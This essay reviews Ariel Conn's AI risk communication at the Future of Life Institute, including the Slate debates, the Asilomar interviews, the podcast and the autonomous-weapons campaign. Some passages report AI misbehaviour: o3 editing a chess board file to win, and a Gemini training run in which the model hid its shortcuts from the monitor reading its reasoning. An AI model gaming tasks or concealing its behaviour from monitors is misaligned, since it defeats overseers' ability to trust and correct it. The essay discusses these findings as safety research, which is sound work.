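# Ariel Conn's work on AI risk communication and autonomous weapons

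## Who is Ariel Conn, and how did she explain AI risk to the public?

Ariel Conn is a science communicator who oversaw media and outreach for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from 2015 to 2019. FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Its main concern is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. During those years it funded and publicised AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Conn explained these ideas to people who knew them mostly from films. She did so through articles, a podcast and interviews whose topics included FLI's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, and a campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. After 2019 she turned to human responsibility for military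 AI.

In her Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile, *Ariel Conn*, Conn says she earned a degree in English, worked in advertising and marketing for a few years, then returned to university for degrees in physics and geophysics and spent a couple of years studying earthquakes. She combined these two backgrounds in science communication, and found FLI at about the same time. The institute's later biography adds that she has worked with NASA, the US National Labs and several universities, and names her as the founder of Mag10 Media, an organisation for better science communication. She advised women entering the field to learn to tell a story, because every science needs more people who can.

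FLI was about a year old when she joined, and had just received a large gift. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", after which Elon Musk announced that he would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that became the program's second funder, FLI first planned to give out $6 million of it through an open call for proposals. Most of the gift would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER (2015). Almost 300 teams applied. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that 37 projects would share the $7 million over three years, with $1.5 million for the largest. Some aimed to teach machines what people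 prefer from their body language, one to build a system that explains its decisions, and another to keep robots and intelligent weapons under human control. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help* reported that Open Philanthropy had contributed $1.2 million, which is presumably why FLI titled its announcement *$11M AI safety research program launched* although this round totalled only $7 million. Little about the grants can be found under Conn's name, and FLI's *Summer 2015 Newsletter*, which reported them, has the byline "admin".

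Conn's own style is easier to recognise from the following spring. She usually explained ideas with a household example, a plain definition and an open question. Her March 2016 column, *News of the Week*, discussed a program that had co-written a short novel, which passed the first round of a Japanese literary competition. She pointed out how much of the story the researchers had supplied, imagined novelists using such a tool for the dreaded first draft, and ended by asking what life would be like if machines surpassed people at even the most creative work. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, which she wrote that December, uses a Roomba to introduce value alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people actually want). The Roomba follows a procedure without any understanding that its owner wants a clean floor, so if the kitten has left a mess on the carpet,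 the Roomba will spread it round the living room.

### Can a machine want anything?

Conn made her fullest and angriest argument between those two pieces, in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016). She was responding to two articles from Future Tense, a feature of the online magazine Slate. In one of them, "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve", the science writer Michael Chorost disputed a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In that scenario, an AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all mental tasks covers the Earth with some worthless product and wipes out life in the process.

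Chorost thought this got motivation wrong. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) reproduces his reasoning at length. He argued that to threaten humanity, an AI must want something, such as to cover the planet in solar panels. When people resist, it must think of countermeasures and want those too. But wanting requires feeling, and software feels nothing, so today's computers "can't even want to keep existing". Chorost added that nobody knows how to make software feel.

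Conn replied that a machine can pursue a goal without having feelings about it. Microsoft Office marks her spelling mistakes without caring how she spells. A robot programmed to prioritize its destination over its path will go around an obstacle without any emotional attachment to arriving. AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion a few weeks earlier without any desire to win.

The spellchecker is a weak example because, much like the Roomba, it applies a rule and stops, and nothing about it would worry Chorost. The robot is a better one because it keeps its goal and changes its method, which is all that the story of resistance requires. Whether to call that "wanting" is a question of vocabulary. Chorost could still have answered that the robot's programmers had foreseen the obstacle and ranked its goals in advance, and that AlphaGo acts only within the game. Neither machine finds a countermeasure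 that its makers had not allowed for.

Later systems have done so. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a test in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs by editing the file that stored the board, and it won no normal games. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. o3 had much the same instruction as AlphaGo, which could only play better Go, but it tampered with the game instead, whether or not it felt anything. The testers gave the models a hopeless task and a board they could edit, so this is a long way from a machine fighting off human resistance. But Chorost's reassurance relied on inferring that a machine without feelings would not act independently, and that inference does not hold.

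Conn's wording is also dated. She wrote that what an AI wants depends on "what it is programmed to do", but nobody programmed o3 to edit the board. Engineers train such systems, and training produces behavior that no one specified. This makes her case for safety research stronger than she knew.

Conn was careful about how much she claimed. She thought it "quite probable" that a superintelligent system would never attempt anything like tiling the Earth, but argued that no one could guarantee it. Asked how such a system might escape notice, she answered "We don't know", which a sceptic could say of any technology. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who argues that disaster would require a sequence of events: human-level AI, then full self-understanding, then successful self-improvement, then a harmful grab for resources, then a failure to switch it off.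 Conn did not estimate the probability of that sequence. But her conclusion, that research is worth funding if the potential loss is large enough, can hold even if disaster is as unlikely as Winfield suggests.

### Punishment and concealment

Chorost also argued that even an AI that did want things would have to develop a moral sense to get by in a human world, because it would face rewards and punishments, some of them from people. Conn replied that, as any child knows, it could also avoid punishment by not getting caught, so punishment might teach a clever system to deceive. People might also fail to punish some harms because they were too complex to recognise. She added that punishment might "antagonize" the system, an odd claim given that she had just accused Chorost of anthropomorphism, though her point about deception doesn't depend on it.

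Ten years later, a training run at Google tested something close to this. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that fed into no production model, a penalty for shortcuts (tricks that score well without doing the task as intended) was applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Over the run, terms associated with such tricks became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that point to them rose by 26%. The share of tricks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of tricks stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its tricks less often.

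This result closely resembles Conn's example of the child. The penalty applied to the reasoning an overseer could read, and that reasoning improved without any improvement in the model's behavior. This isn't evidence that the model planned to deceive, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and leaving out a few incriminating words scored well. Even at the end, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning. The comparison run explains the missing words but leaves open why the shortcuts became more common. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote, while Chorost had meant punishment for actions.

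So a weaker version of Chorost's claim still holds: a punisher who saw every deed might well teach good conduct. But no real monitor sees every deed. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training on reward can favour breaking a rule whenever the violation still brings a net gain in reward after an imperfect monitor's penalties.

Chorost still hoped that evolution could make machines moral. He argued that they would acquire sensations only by living through something like natural selection, in surroundings "lethally complex" enough to kill off the failures, and that moral intuitions would follow. Conn replied that a plane has none of a bird's biochemistry yet flies higher, faster and farther, so a superintelligence need not resemble a human mind. The analogy is sound about ability, but she was answering a sentence about sensations,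 not intelligence. It supports her case better in an aside, where she notes that when a plane and a bird collide, the bird comes off worse. Engineers might build a capable machine without ever giving it a moral sense. SelfAwarePatterns, which had agreed with Chorost about wanting, was harsher than Conn about evolved morals, arguing that selection might as easily produce those of a shark, which eats its siblings in the womb.

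Her best reply to Chorost accepts, for the sake of argument, that AIs will climb an "escalator of reason", as humans have, and grow less violent as they trade with people and meet resistance to bad behaviour. She wrote that Chorost never explains how people are to survive the early stages.

### Whose values?

The other Slate article, *How to Be Good* (Elkus, 2016), criticized Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell had called for AI "provably aligned with human values". Elkus objected that the real question was "which humans ought to decide those values", arguing that machines reflect the communities that build them and that no algorithm can avoid this. A Japanese care robot, for example, treats the elderly acceptably because its programmers know Japanese society. Supporters of Donald Trump would give a machine different values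 than supporters of Bernie Sanders would. Elkus also argued that Russell's talk of trade-offs and value functions already presumes a utilitarian machine, one that adds up benefits and harms. If machines are to learn values from films and books, Elkus asked, could one learn about race in America from *The Birth of a Nation*, the silent film that celebrates the Ku Klux Klan?

Conn replied that Russell had asked this question in all his published talks. At CERN that January, he had listed "values differ across individuals and cultures" as one of the obvious difficulties. At the World Economic Forum in 2015, he had predicted that moral philosophy would become a key industry sector. As for the film, a machine could watch every film, then read the reviews and follow how public reactions changed over the years.

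Conn was right about Russell's record, which Elkus had judged carelessly from a single interview, but she was also careless in her reading of Elkus. She has him saying that a man of Russell's background has no right to work on the problem. In *How to Be Good*, Elkus asks what gives such scientists the right to determine how a machine encodes human values, and whether everyone ought to have a say. Conn dismissed this question about power as an ad hominem. Elkus also wrote of a cross-section of culture and picked an ugly example from it; he did not claim that a machine would see only one film. Conn suggested adding the film's reviews, but this raises his question again, because someone must decide how much weight to give the audiences of 1915 against those of today. She wrote that societies, officials, policy makers and the robot's owners would have to choose the values, but did not say what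 happens when they disagree.

FLI also republished a milder reply, *Too smart for our own good?*, from Matt Scherer's blog Law and AI. Scherer too accuses Elkus of building straw men out of snippets, but he grants the main point, that many people reject utilitarianism on religious or individualist grounds and are largely missing from the conferences where specialists discuss AI safety. He suspected that Russell and Elkus disagreed less than Elkus thought, and Russell's later statements support this. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that nobody he knows in alignment work believes in one universal set of values to put into the machine. According to a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, it was still unclear whether machines can learn the subtler human values at all by watching people.

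### Does bad press harm research?

Conn ended by criticizing journalism in general. She argued that articles like Elkus's make leading researchers look incompetent and raise fears about AI, which turns the public against the subject and makes research money harder to raise. She named no project that had lost funding this way, and FLI's own short history suggests the opposite. Its grants came amid headlines about killer machines; Engadget mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and Business Insider wrote of AI "killing us all". Fear may well reduce funding for AI research as a whole while increasing it for safety research, but Conn did not distinguish the two. One billionaire's gift is weak evidence about public funding, but she offered no evidence for her own claim. She also had a stake in the matter because her employer was funding the kind of research she feared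 would lose money, and her article does not mention this.

Her complaint that scientists rarely get to defend themselves does not fit Russell well. By her own account, Slate ran a decent interview with him two days after Elkus's piece. Later in 2016, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered another critic in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. A less famous researcher might have had neither chance. Her claim that a rebuttal does not undo the original article is better supported. In March 2017, eleven months after her article, Shermer told readers that AI was no cause for alarm and quoted Chorost's line about rewards and punishments in support, without mentioning any reply.

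## What did her interviews and podcasts with AI researchers bring out?

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought engineers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and company leaders to Asilomar, in California, to find out whether people in the field shared a vision for AI. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the meeting produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Before the meeting, FLI collected existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, listed the views in them and shortened the list by looking for overlaps. It then surveyed the people who were coming and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added some principles, improved others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. Finally, FLI polled all the attendees on every version, and each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of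 them. The account has the byline "The FLI Team" and does not credit Conn with drafting anything.

Conn later interviewed researchers who had signed the Asilomar AI Principles and used their answers in weekly articles, each of which covered a single principle and ended with questions for the reader. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 13 of these articles and 15 full interviews, along with rules for commenting. A text that nine in ten people from such different fields will accept is likely to leave its most difficult terms undefined, and the signatories spent much of their time with Conn debating what those terms meant.

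Conn asked everyone much the same questions, so her own thinking shows mainly in her follow-ups. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher doubts that anyone could verify a superintelligent machine and suggests that people with technologically enhanced brains might help oversee it. Conn asked whether a highly intelligent augmented person would raise similar issues, and Schneider conceded that one might. Conn also asked how anyone would put the principles into practice, and Schneider said she had no idea how to do so worldwide.

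### Aligning machines with human values

Under the tenth principle, designers should build "highly autonomous" AI systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017) introduces the problem with a comparison that Stuart Russell likes to make. King Midas only wanted to be rich, but he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and his loved ones turned to gold too. A machine could do similar damage without malice. Robots will "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", said Anca Dragan, a roboticist and colleague of Russell's at Berkeley.

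On the usual definition, an AI agent maximises expected utility: it scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. This assumes that somebody has supplied the right scores. Dragan argues most fully in *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017) that people, including AI experts, are bad at supplying them. Her group would instead have the machine stay uncertain about its objective and treat what people tell it as evidence of what they really want.

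A genie might think it equally likely that Midas wants everything to be gold or that he wants to be rich. Midas then pulls his daughter out of reach. If he is nine times likelier to do that when he wants to be rich than when he wants everything to be gold, the genie should now be 90% confident that he wants to be rich, and should leave the girl alone. A genie that was already certain he wanted everything to be gold would learn nothing from this and would still try to turn her to gold. The method works only if the true wish is among the possibilities the genie considers and Midas's behavior reveals it.

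Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, thought the word "assured" was too strong. He said that much of what people value is innate and that machine learning and introspection may never capture it completely, so the text should say something like "we'll do our best". Under the original wording, designers who couldn't assure alignment would have to leave the system unbuilt, but under Bengio's they could go ahead. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, objected to the word "highly". He thought that even a "lowly" autonomous system should be aligned, and that practice on today's machines would help with future ones. Conn reported both suggestions and did not choose between them.

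Other interviewees told her that people disagree about values, and that shared values change over time. She had given this difficulty little attention in her dispute with Slate the year before. This time she asked her readers how AI can be aligned with both them and everyone else, and what stops one person's ideal AI from making another person's life harder.

### How much effort does a small risk deserve?

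The twenty-first principle calls for efforts against the risks of AI, especially catastrophic ones, that are "commensurate with their expected impact". Conn begins *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) by arguing that more advanced technology can do wider harm, since a badly swung hammer hurts one person, a car crash several and a plane crash hundreds. She adds that AI is a tool and "not inherently good or bad". One of her six experts, the philosopher Patrick Lin, calls the neutrality of technology a myth in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), citing health apps that could not track women's periods because the man who programmed them had not thought of it. Conn's article quotes Lin at length from this interview but leaves that part out.

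Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the simplest case for acting, which was that even a small probability of extinction becomes very serious "once multiplied by all the people it will affect". Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that the probability was not zero and that the impact could be very high, and he thought this was reason enough for part of the field to take the matter seriously.

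Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the principle but disliked its hint that AI has a significant chance of ending humanity. He expected machines with narrow superhuman skills long before any general intelligence, and thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on what it had the power to do. Knight Capital's trading software was far less intelligent than the Go program AlphaGo, yet it lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo had never hurt anyone. Weld feared that concern about general AI would distract people from such cases. His example is good, but he offered no evidence of the distraction. His favourite project, building machines that can explain what they have learned, also counts against it, because he said people would need such explanations from both today's medical software and any future general intelligence.

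Lin objected to the arithmetic. He gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but has a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. Lin did not work out the totals, but with 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 billion divided by 100 million, or 80 lives. If the catastrophe would also prevent 10^16 future people from being born, counting them raises the expected loss to 100 million lives. That is more than a million times larger, without any new information about AI. Even if the catastrophe were a thousand times less likely, the larger figure would still be 100,000 lives, and no one can tell such tiny probabilities apart.

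This is a serious problem for Yampolskiy's argument and for Conn's 2016 conclusion that research is worth funding if the potential loss is large enough. Both let the size of the loss make up for almost any improbability. The problem is much smaller for someone who puts the risk at 1%, because the expected loss is then 80 million people alive today, without counting future generations. So the dispute depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and none of the six gave Conn an estimate. Lin's figure was only an example. He also asked whether "commensurate" meant in proportion to the probability, the damage, or the product of the two.

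Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that attention to a risk should be proportional to how useful that attention is likely to be. In an invented example, one risk has an expected toll of a million lives, and $100 million of research would reduce it by a hundredth of a percent, saving 100. A second risk has an expected toll of 10,000, and the same money would halve it, saving 5,000. The principle as written ties effort to expected toll, so the first risk would get a hundred times as much effort as the second. On Soares's version, the money should go to the second, at least until the easy gains there run out. His test is the better guide to spending, but it is harder to apply because it requires estimating how much good research will do before it is done.

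Conn had drawn her interviewees from supporters of the Asilomar AI Principles, so even the critics in her series were friendly to the document. Dragan had signed it but worried about turning the principles into policy, since a law is as hard to write correctly as a robot's objective. Bill Hibbard, who writes on the ethics of AI and had attended FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, refused to sign. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, notes that the principles require openness only about why an AI system caused harm and how it reached a judicial decision. None obliges developers to tell the public what their advanced systems are for and how they work. Without that, Hibbard argued, people must trust "technology elites" to keep the principles and to settle their ambiguities fairly. Hibbard answered the objection that openness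 would help criminals by saying that respectable firms hide things too, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

FLI had not invited Hibbard to Asilomar, and the 90% threshold measured agreement only among the people it had invited. In her series, Conn asked some signatories what was missing from the list, but she did not ask anyone who had declined to sign.

### The podcast

Conn began hosting the monthly Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast in July 2016, according to the *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018). The institute's feed also includes earlier interviews about climate, from December 2015, and nuclear risk, from January 2016. The July episode was about whether earthquakes, which Conn had studied, could be an existential risk. The August guests were Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Later episodes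 covered AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and autonomous weapons, and Conn also hosted a climate series called *Not Cool*. Her colleague Lucas Perry began a separate series on value alignment in April 2018. By 2026 the host was Gus Docker.

Conn liked to begin with an everyday case. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), she pointed out that a vegetarian and an omnivore can both sincerely say that harming animals is bad. She then imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, meaning as fast as the law allows, give or take some moderate speeding, rather than as fast as physics allows. Next she asked her guests for definitions, then asked who besides engineers should take part, and finally asked what worried them and what gave them hope.

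Both guests worked with her at FLI, but they still raised real difficulties. Chita-Tegmark, a social psychologist, asked whether people can convey their preferences to a machine, or even know what those preferences are. This directly challenges Dragan's proposal, which relies on human behaviour as evidence. Both guests had helped organise a workshop on value alignment the previous December, where a roboticist begged the ethicists to "just tell me what to implement". Perry said the participants could not agree on even the minimal conditions for safely releasing an AI with general, human-like abilities.

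Conn's best question, which came from a book by the philosopher Paula Boddington, was why people should always keep control of AI if they need it to help them make better moral decisions. She told listeners that FLI had helped to fund the book. Perry could not see the point of keeping control if alignment succeeds and machines become more moral than their makers. Chita-Tegmark agreed about that distant case but warned against removing human control before anyone had properly tested the machines. Her caution matters more than Perry's ideal, because a machine that only seems to have good values would look just as fit to operate without human control. Conn did not press Perry on this.

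She met more resistance from outsiders. *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies With Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, from November 2017, featured two scholars who study how societies handle new technology. Conn asked them to define risk, which she thought must mean different things to a new parent, a medical researcher and a rock climber. Maynard gave the textbook answer, harm combined with probability, then broadened it to include any threat to something people value, such as a job or a sense of identity. Stilgoe thought the word left too much out. He said new technology tends to benefit the powerful even when it works perfectly, and calling that a risk "isn't quite getting there". Conn said she would count growing inequality as a risk.

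When she turned to superintelligence, both guests in effect criticised her employer's priorities. Maynard said it made no sense to him to spend millions of dollars on a hypothetical threat at the expense of work on biased algorithms and automated decisions that are already here. Stilgoe added that scientists assessing a danger tend to frame it so that the answer is more science. In the debate about superintelligence, he said, the answer was usually "more AI, not less AI", with engineers delivering it and politicians not involved. The criticism was a fair one to put to FLI's spokeswoman, since FLI had given most of Musk's money to technical research, but she did not respond to it.

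Conn challenged Maynard when he said that some technologists keep quiet about risks for fear that an alarmed public would stop their work. She was "not convinced" that telling people would have that effect. Maynard replied that the danger was real but small, because most people hear about a new technology and get on with their lives, and that people are far angrier when they later find out that someone hid something. Eighteen months earlier, Conn had argued that alarming articles turn the public against AI and make research money harder to raise. The two views are consistent if she thinks that only distorted warnings do damage, but she never said so. She came closest when she complained that the press made Elon Musk sound more extreme than he was, this time disclosing that he supported FLI. Her guests did not take her side; they called the media a convenient target and thought that experts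 should learn to explain themselves better.

Stilgoe wanted the public to share control over technology. Conn returned to public involvement in June 2018, when she interviewed Charlie Oliver and Randi Williams about Mission AI, a project to bring technologists and the public together. According to Kumar, they discussed how children relate to assistants such as Alexa, and why AI may not be the "great equalizer" it appears to be. Most of her other guests were experts, and a podcast like that can inform the public without giving them a say in what anyone builds.

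### Three years of breakthroughs

Each January, Conn reviewed the past year's AI research with two guests. Her guests for 2016 were Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, and Richard Mallah of FLI. In *AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah* (Conn, 2017), Goodfellow says earlier systems had impressed people by copying human abilities, while AlphaGo surpassed those abilities by playing against itself. Google's new translation system had closed slightly more than half the gap in quality between older software and human translators. Other programs could draw a picture from a sentence, propose new drug molecules or, in a few cases, design better neural networks than people had.

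Mallah worried about how quickly systems were becoming more general, and about at what point developers should start applying every known safety technique. He thought the field had not reached that point yet. General-purpose systems are now common, though their skills are uneven. An April 2026 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast discussed why they can solve hard coding and mathematics problems but still fail at simple tasks.

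Goodfellow worried more about jobs, fearing that automation would create very many losers and a few people who "win big". Mallah shared the fear but also hoped that automation would take over the drudgery in people's jobs and leave them more creative work.

For the Future of Life Institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018), Mallah and Chelsea Finn, a doctoral student at Berkeley, chose the topics, and Conn mainly pressed them to explain their points plainly. When Mallah described a way to translate between languages without learning from translated texts, Conn asked him to explain it without mentioning vector spaces. "That's difficult," he said. After Conn offered a guess of her own, Finn explained that every language has words for people, animals and actions, and that the program lines up the patterns these words form in one language with the patterns in another.

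The guests also praised AlphaZero, which had mastered chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. Finn pointed out that a computer can simulate a board game perfectly but not the physical world, and that the physical world provides no score. A method from that year addressed the lack of a score by having people compare pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and choose the better one. The machine learned from their choices. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

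Finn worried that systems trained on one part of the population do badly on the rest. A self-driving car that had learned in mostly white neighbourhoods, for example, might be worse at recognising pedestrians of colour. She also feared that people would put fake images and videos of events into the news, which Conn called "some of the scariest stuff I've seen". In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 addressed part of this problem by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It does not cover the fake news footage Finn had in mind.

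The Future of Life Institute's *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy* (2019) featured Yampolskiy and Krueger, a doctoral student in Montreal. Their topics included the growing scale of AI systems, AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins), and why talk of "breakthroughs" can mislead. Conn's own series contains an example. In June 2017, researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody mentioned the paper in the series' review of 2017, and it appeared a year later as the last item on the list of papers for the 2018 episode.

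## What case did she and FLI make against autonomous weapons?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018) reports that in November 2018 Russia alone pushed the other members into cutting the next year's talks from ten days to seven. FLI wanted CCW members to negotiate a binding ban. After the April 2018 meeting, Davey's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018) counted 26 states in favour of a ban and five that rejected negotiating any new law: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

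Nearly all the states agreed that people should keep control over such weapons, but they disagreed about what "meaningful human control" would require. Conn asked Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard, about this in *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that Conn recorded at the talks in 2019. Docherty said the term had no legal definition yet but named some likely criteria. The operator should have enough information to decide whether to use the weapon. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and it should not operate too far in time or space from the person who deploys it. By these criteria, an officer keeps a good deal of control over a drone sent with ten minutes' fuel to destroy a radar station the officer has just identified, but very little over one sent into a city for a week to look for armed men.

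### Cheap weapons and an arms race

FLI addressed the CCW in August 2018 and March 2019 and published both statements without naming the speaker. Conn represented FLI at the talks, and a biography says she has spoken at the UN about autonomous weapons, but this doesn't establish that she delivered either statement. This section therefore attributes the arguments to FLI.

Most of the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018) comes from a letter that nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed. They warned that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons need no costly or rare materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them, and some would reach the black market. Terrorists, dictators who want to control their own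 people, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing could buy them there. The signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles had already agreed that states should avoid such a race.

The low cost makes the weapons dangerous, but it also makes a ban hard to enforce. A nuclear programme needs uranium and large plants, which inspectors can look for. An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, and Conn herself pointed out on the podcast that someone could download that software onto a harmless drone. A treaty might still stop states from making such weapons by the million, which would keep the most advanced versions off the black market, but it could do little about crude ones.

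FLI distinguished weapons by who chooses the target. It opposed armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-set criteria, but accepted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. The ban would cover only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and FLI did not explain what counts as offensive. A state that installs a gun to fire by itself at anyone who crosses a border considers that gun defensive. Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International, another of Conn's podcast guests, feared that sentry weapons like those on the border between the two Koreas would spread.

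Besides the researchers, the statement cited 137 chief executives of AI and robotics companies who had asked the UN to act, and nearly 240 organisations and more than 3,000 individuals who had pledged not to help develop, make, trade or use such weapons. By the following March, FLI counted over 4,500 researchers and nearly 4,000 individual pledges. These people are good judges of whether engineers can build the weapons, but the prediction of an arms race depends on how armies react to one another, about which they have no special knowledge. FLI added that most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" and set off a public backlash against it. In 2016, Conn had raised much the same worry about bad journalism.

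### Unreliable machines and trusting people

*2019 Statement to the United Nations in Support of a Ban* (Gronlund, 2019) gives the text of FLI's second speech, in which FLI argued that the technology does not work well enough. Researchers at Auburn University had found that image recognition software failed to recognise familiar objects in unnatural positions, such as a school bus or a fire truck lying on its side. FLI reasoned that an autonomous weapon would rely on the same kind of software to interpret its sensor data, and that a battlefield is full of overturned and broken things.

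That is a good reason to keep such software away from weapons until it improves, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because engineers can add overturned buses to the training pictures and test again. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had raised this objection three years earlier in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). It told delegates that bans based on the current state of technology "make little sense", since the sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians.

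FLI partly answered this by calling the Auburn result one of many cases in which software fails because it does not understand an image's context, and war will keep producing scenes that nobody thought to include in a test. But this is an argument for much harsher tests and for keeping the weapons out of use until they pass. FLI claimed only that algorithms would not be trustworthy "anytime soon".

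FLI's other example came from Georgia Tech, where a fire alarm interrupted students who were working alone on a test. Each could leave by a clearly marked exit nearby or follow a robot that led away from it. By FLI's account, almost every student followed the robot, and students still did so after being warned that it couldn't be trusted. FLI also cited a newspaper report that pilots of the Boeing 737 Max had only 40 seconds to correct the plane's malfunctioning software.

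The experiment is evidence against a popular compromise, in which the weapon picks a target and a person approves or stops the attack. If people under pressure do whatever the machine suggests, their approval is a weak safeguard. But the participants were students in a sudden emergency, not trained soldiers, and armies might reduce the effect by training operators or giving them more time. So the result supports better design and testing of the human and machine together at least as much as it supports a ban.

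The students' trust in the robot also casts doubt on one of the uses FLI considered acceptable. FLI encouraged armies to adopt AI that improves the "situational awareness" of soldiers in the loop, but those soldiers could trust a false warning just as the students trusted the robot. FLI may have noticed this, because it asked for a treaty under which algorithms could neither make the decision to harm a human nor "unduly influence" it. Such a treaty would cover any software that recommends targets, as well as the weapons FLI had described in August.

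In August 2018 FLI described frighteningly effective weapons, and in March 2019 it described software that could not recognise a bus. Both descriptions can be true, because a warlord who wants to clear a village of one ethnic group may not care if his drones kill some of the wrong people, while an army that obeys the laws of war has to care. Better software would therefore answer much of the March 2019 speech, but it would not ease the fear of warlords and might make it worse.

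### Conn and her guests in Geneva

Conn argued her own views on the podcast more than she usually did. The argument that affected her most, from a list FLI had drawn up, was that drones as small and cheap as smartphones, with GPS and face recognition, would let anyone carry out a "risk-free anonymous assassination". She also said that a soldier might refuse an order to murder civilians, but a programmed weapon will do whatever its program requires. She thought defence was impossible because a hacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender must stop every attack and keep up with every change in the technology.

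She also argued that if the world cannot agree that AI should not kill people, it has little hope of agreeing on the values that other AI systems should follow. This argument is less convincing, because states find agreement hardest where they stand to lose a military advantage. For example, rivals that could not agree about missiles have long shared rules for air traffic.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist who had just founded Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, compared autonomous weapons with medicine. The American Medical Association deliberately uses the term "augmented intelligence" because it regards a clinician's judgment as irreplaceable. Javorsky found it absurd that people insist on human judgment when AI helps save a life but discuss removing it when AI takes one. She most feared a weapon that could select its victims by face or neighbourhood at scale. She wanted states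 to declare such weapons immoral by the end of that year, after which she feared it might be too late to prevent them. Her deadline was too early. Seven years later, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but no army has deployed them widely.

Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, worried that programmers might, on purpose or by accident, build in targeting by skin colour, religious dress or sex, and that face recognition might misread people on the autism spectrum. As an example of bias, Acheson cited existing drone strikes, which often target men of military age and so treat all men as militants. But people chose those targets, so the example shows that human control does not remove bias. Software could still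 apply the same prejudice faster and to many more people.

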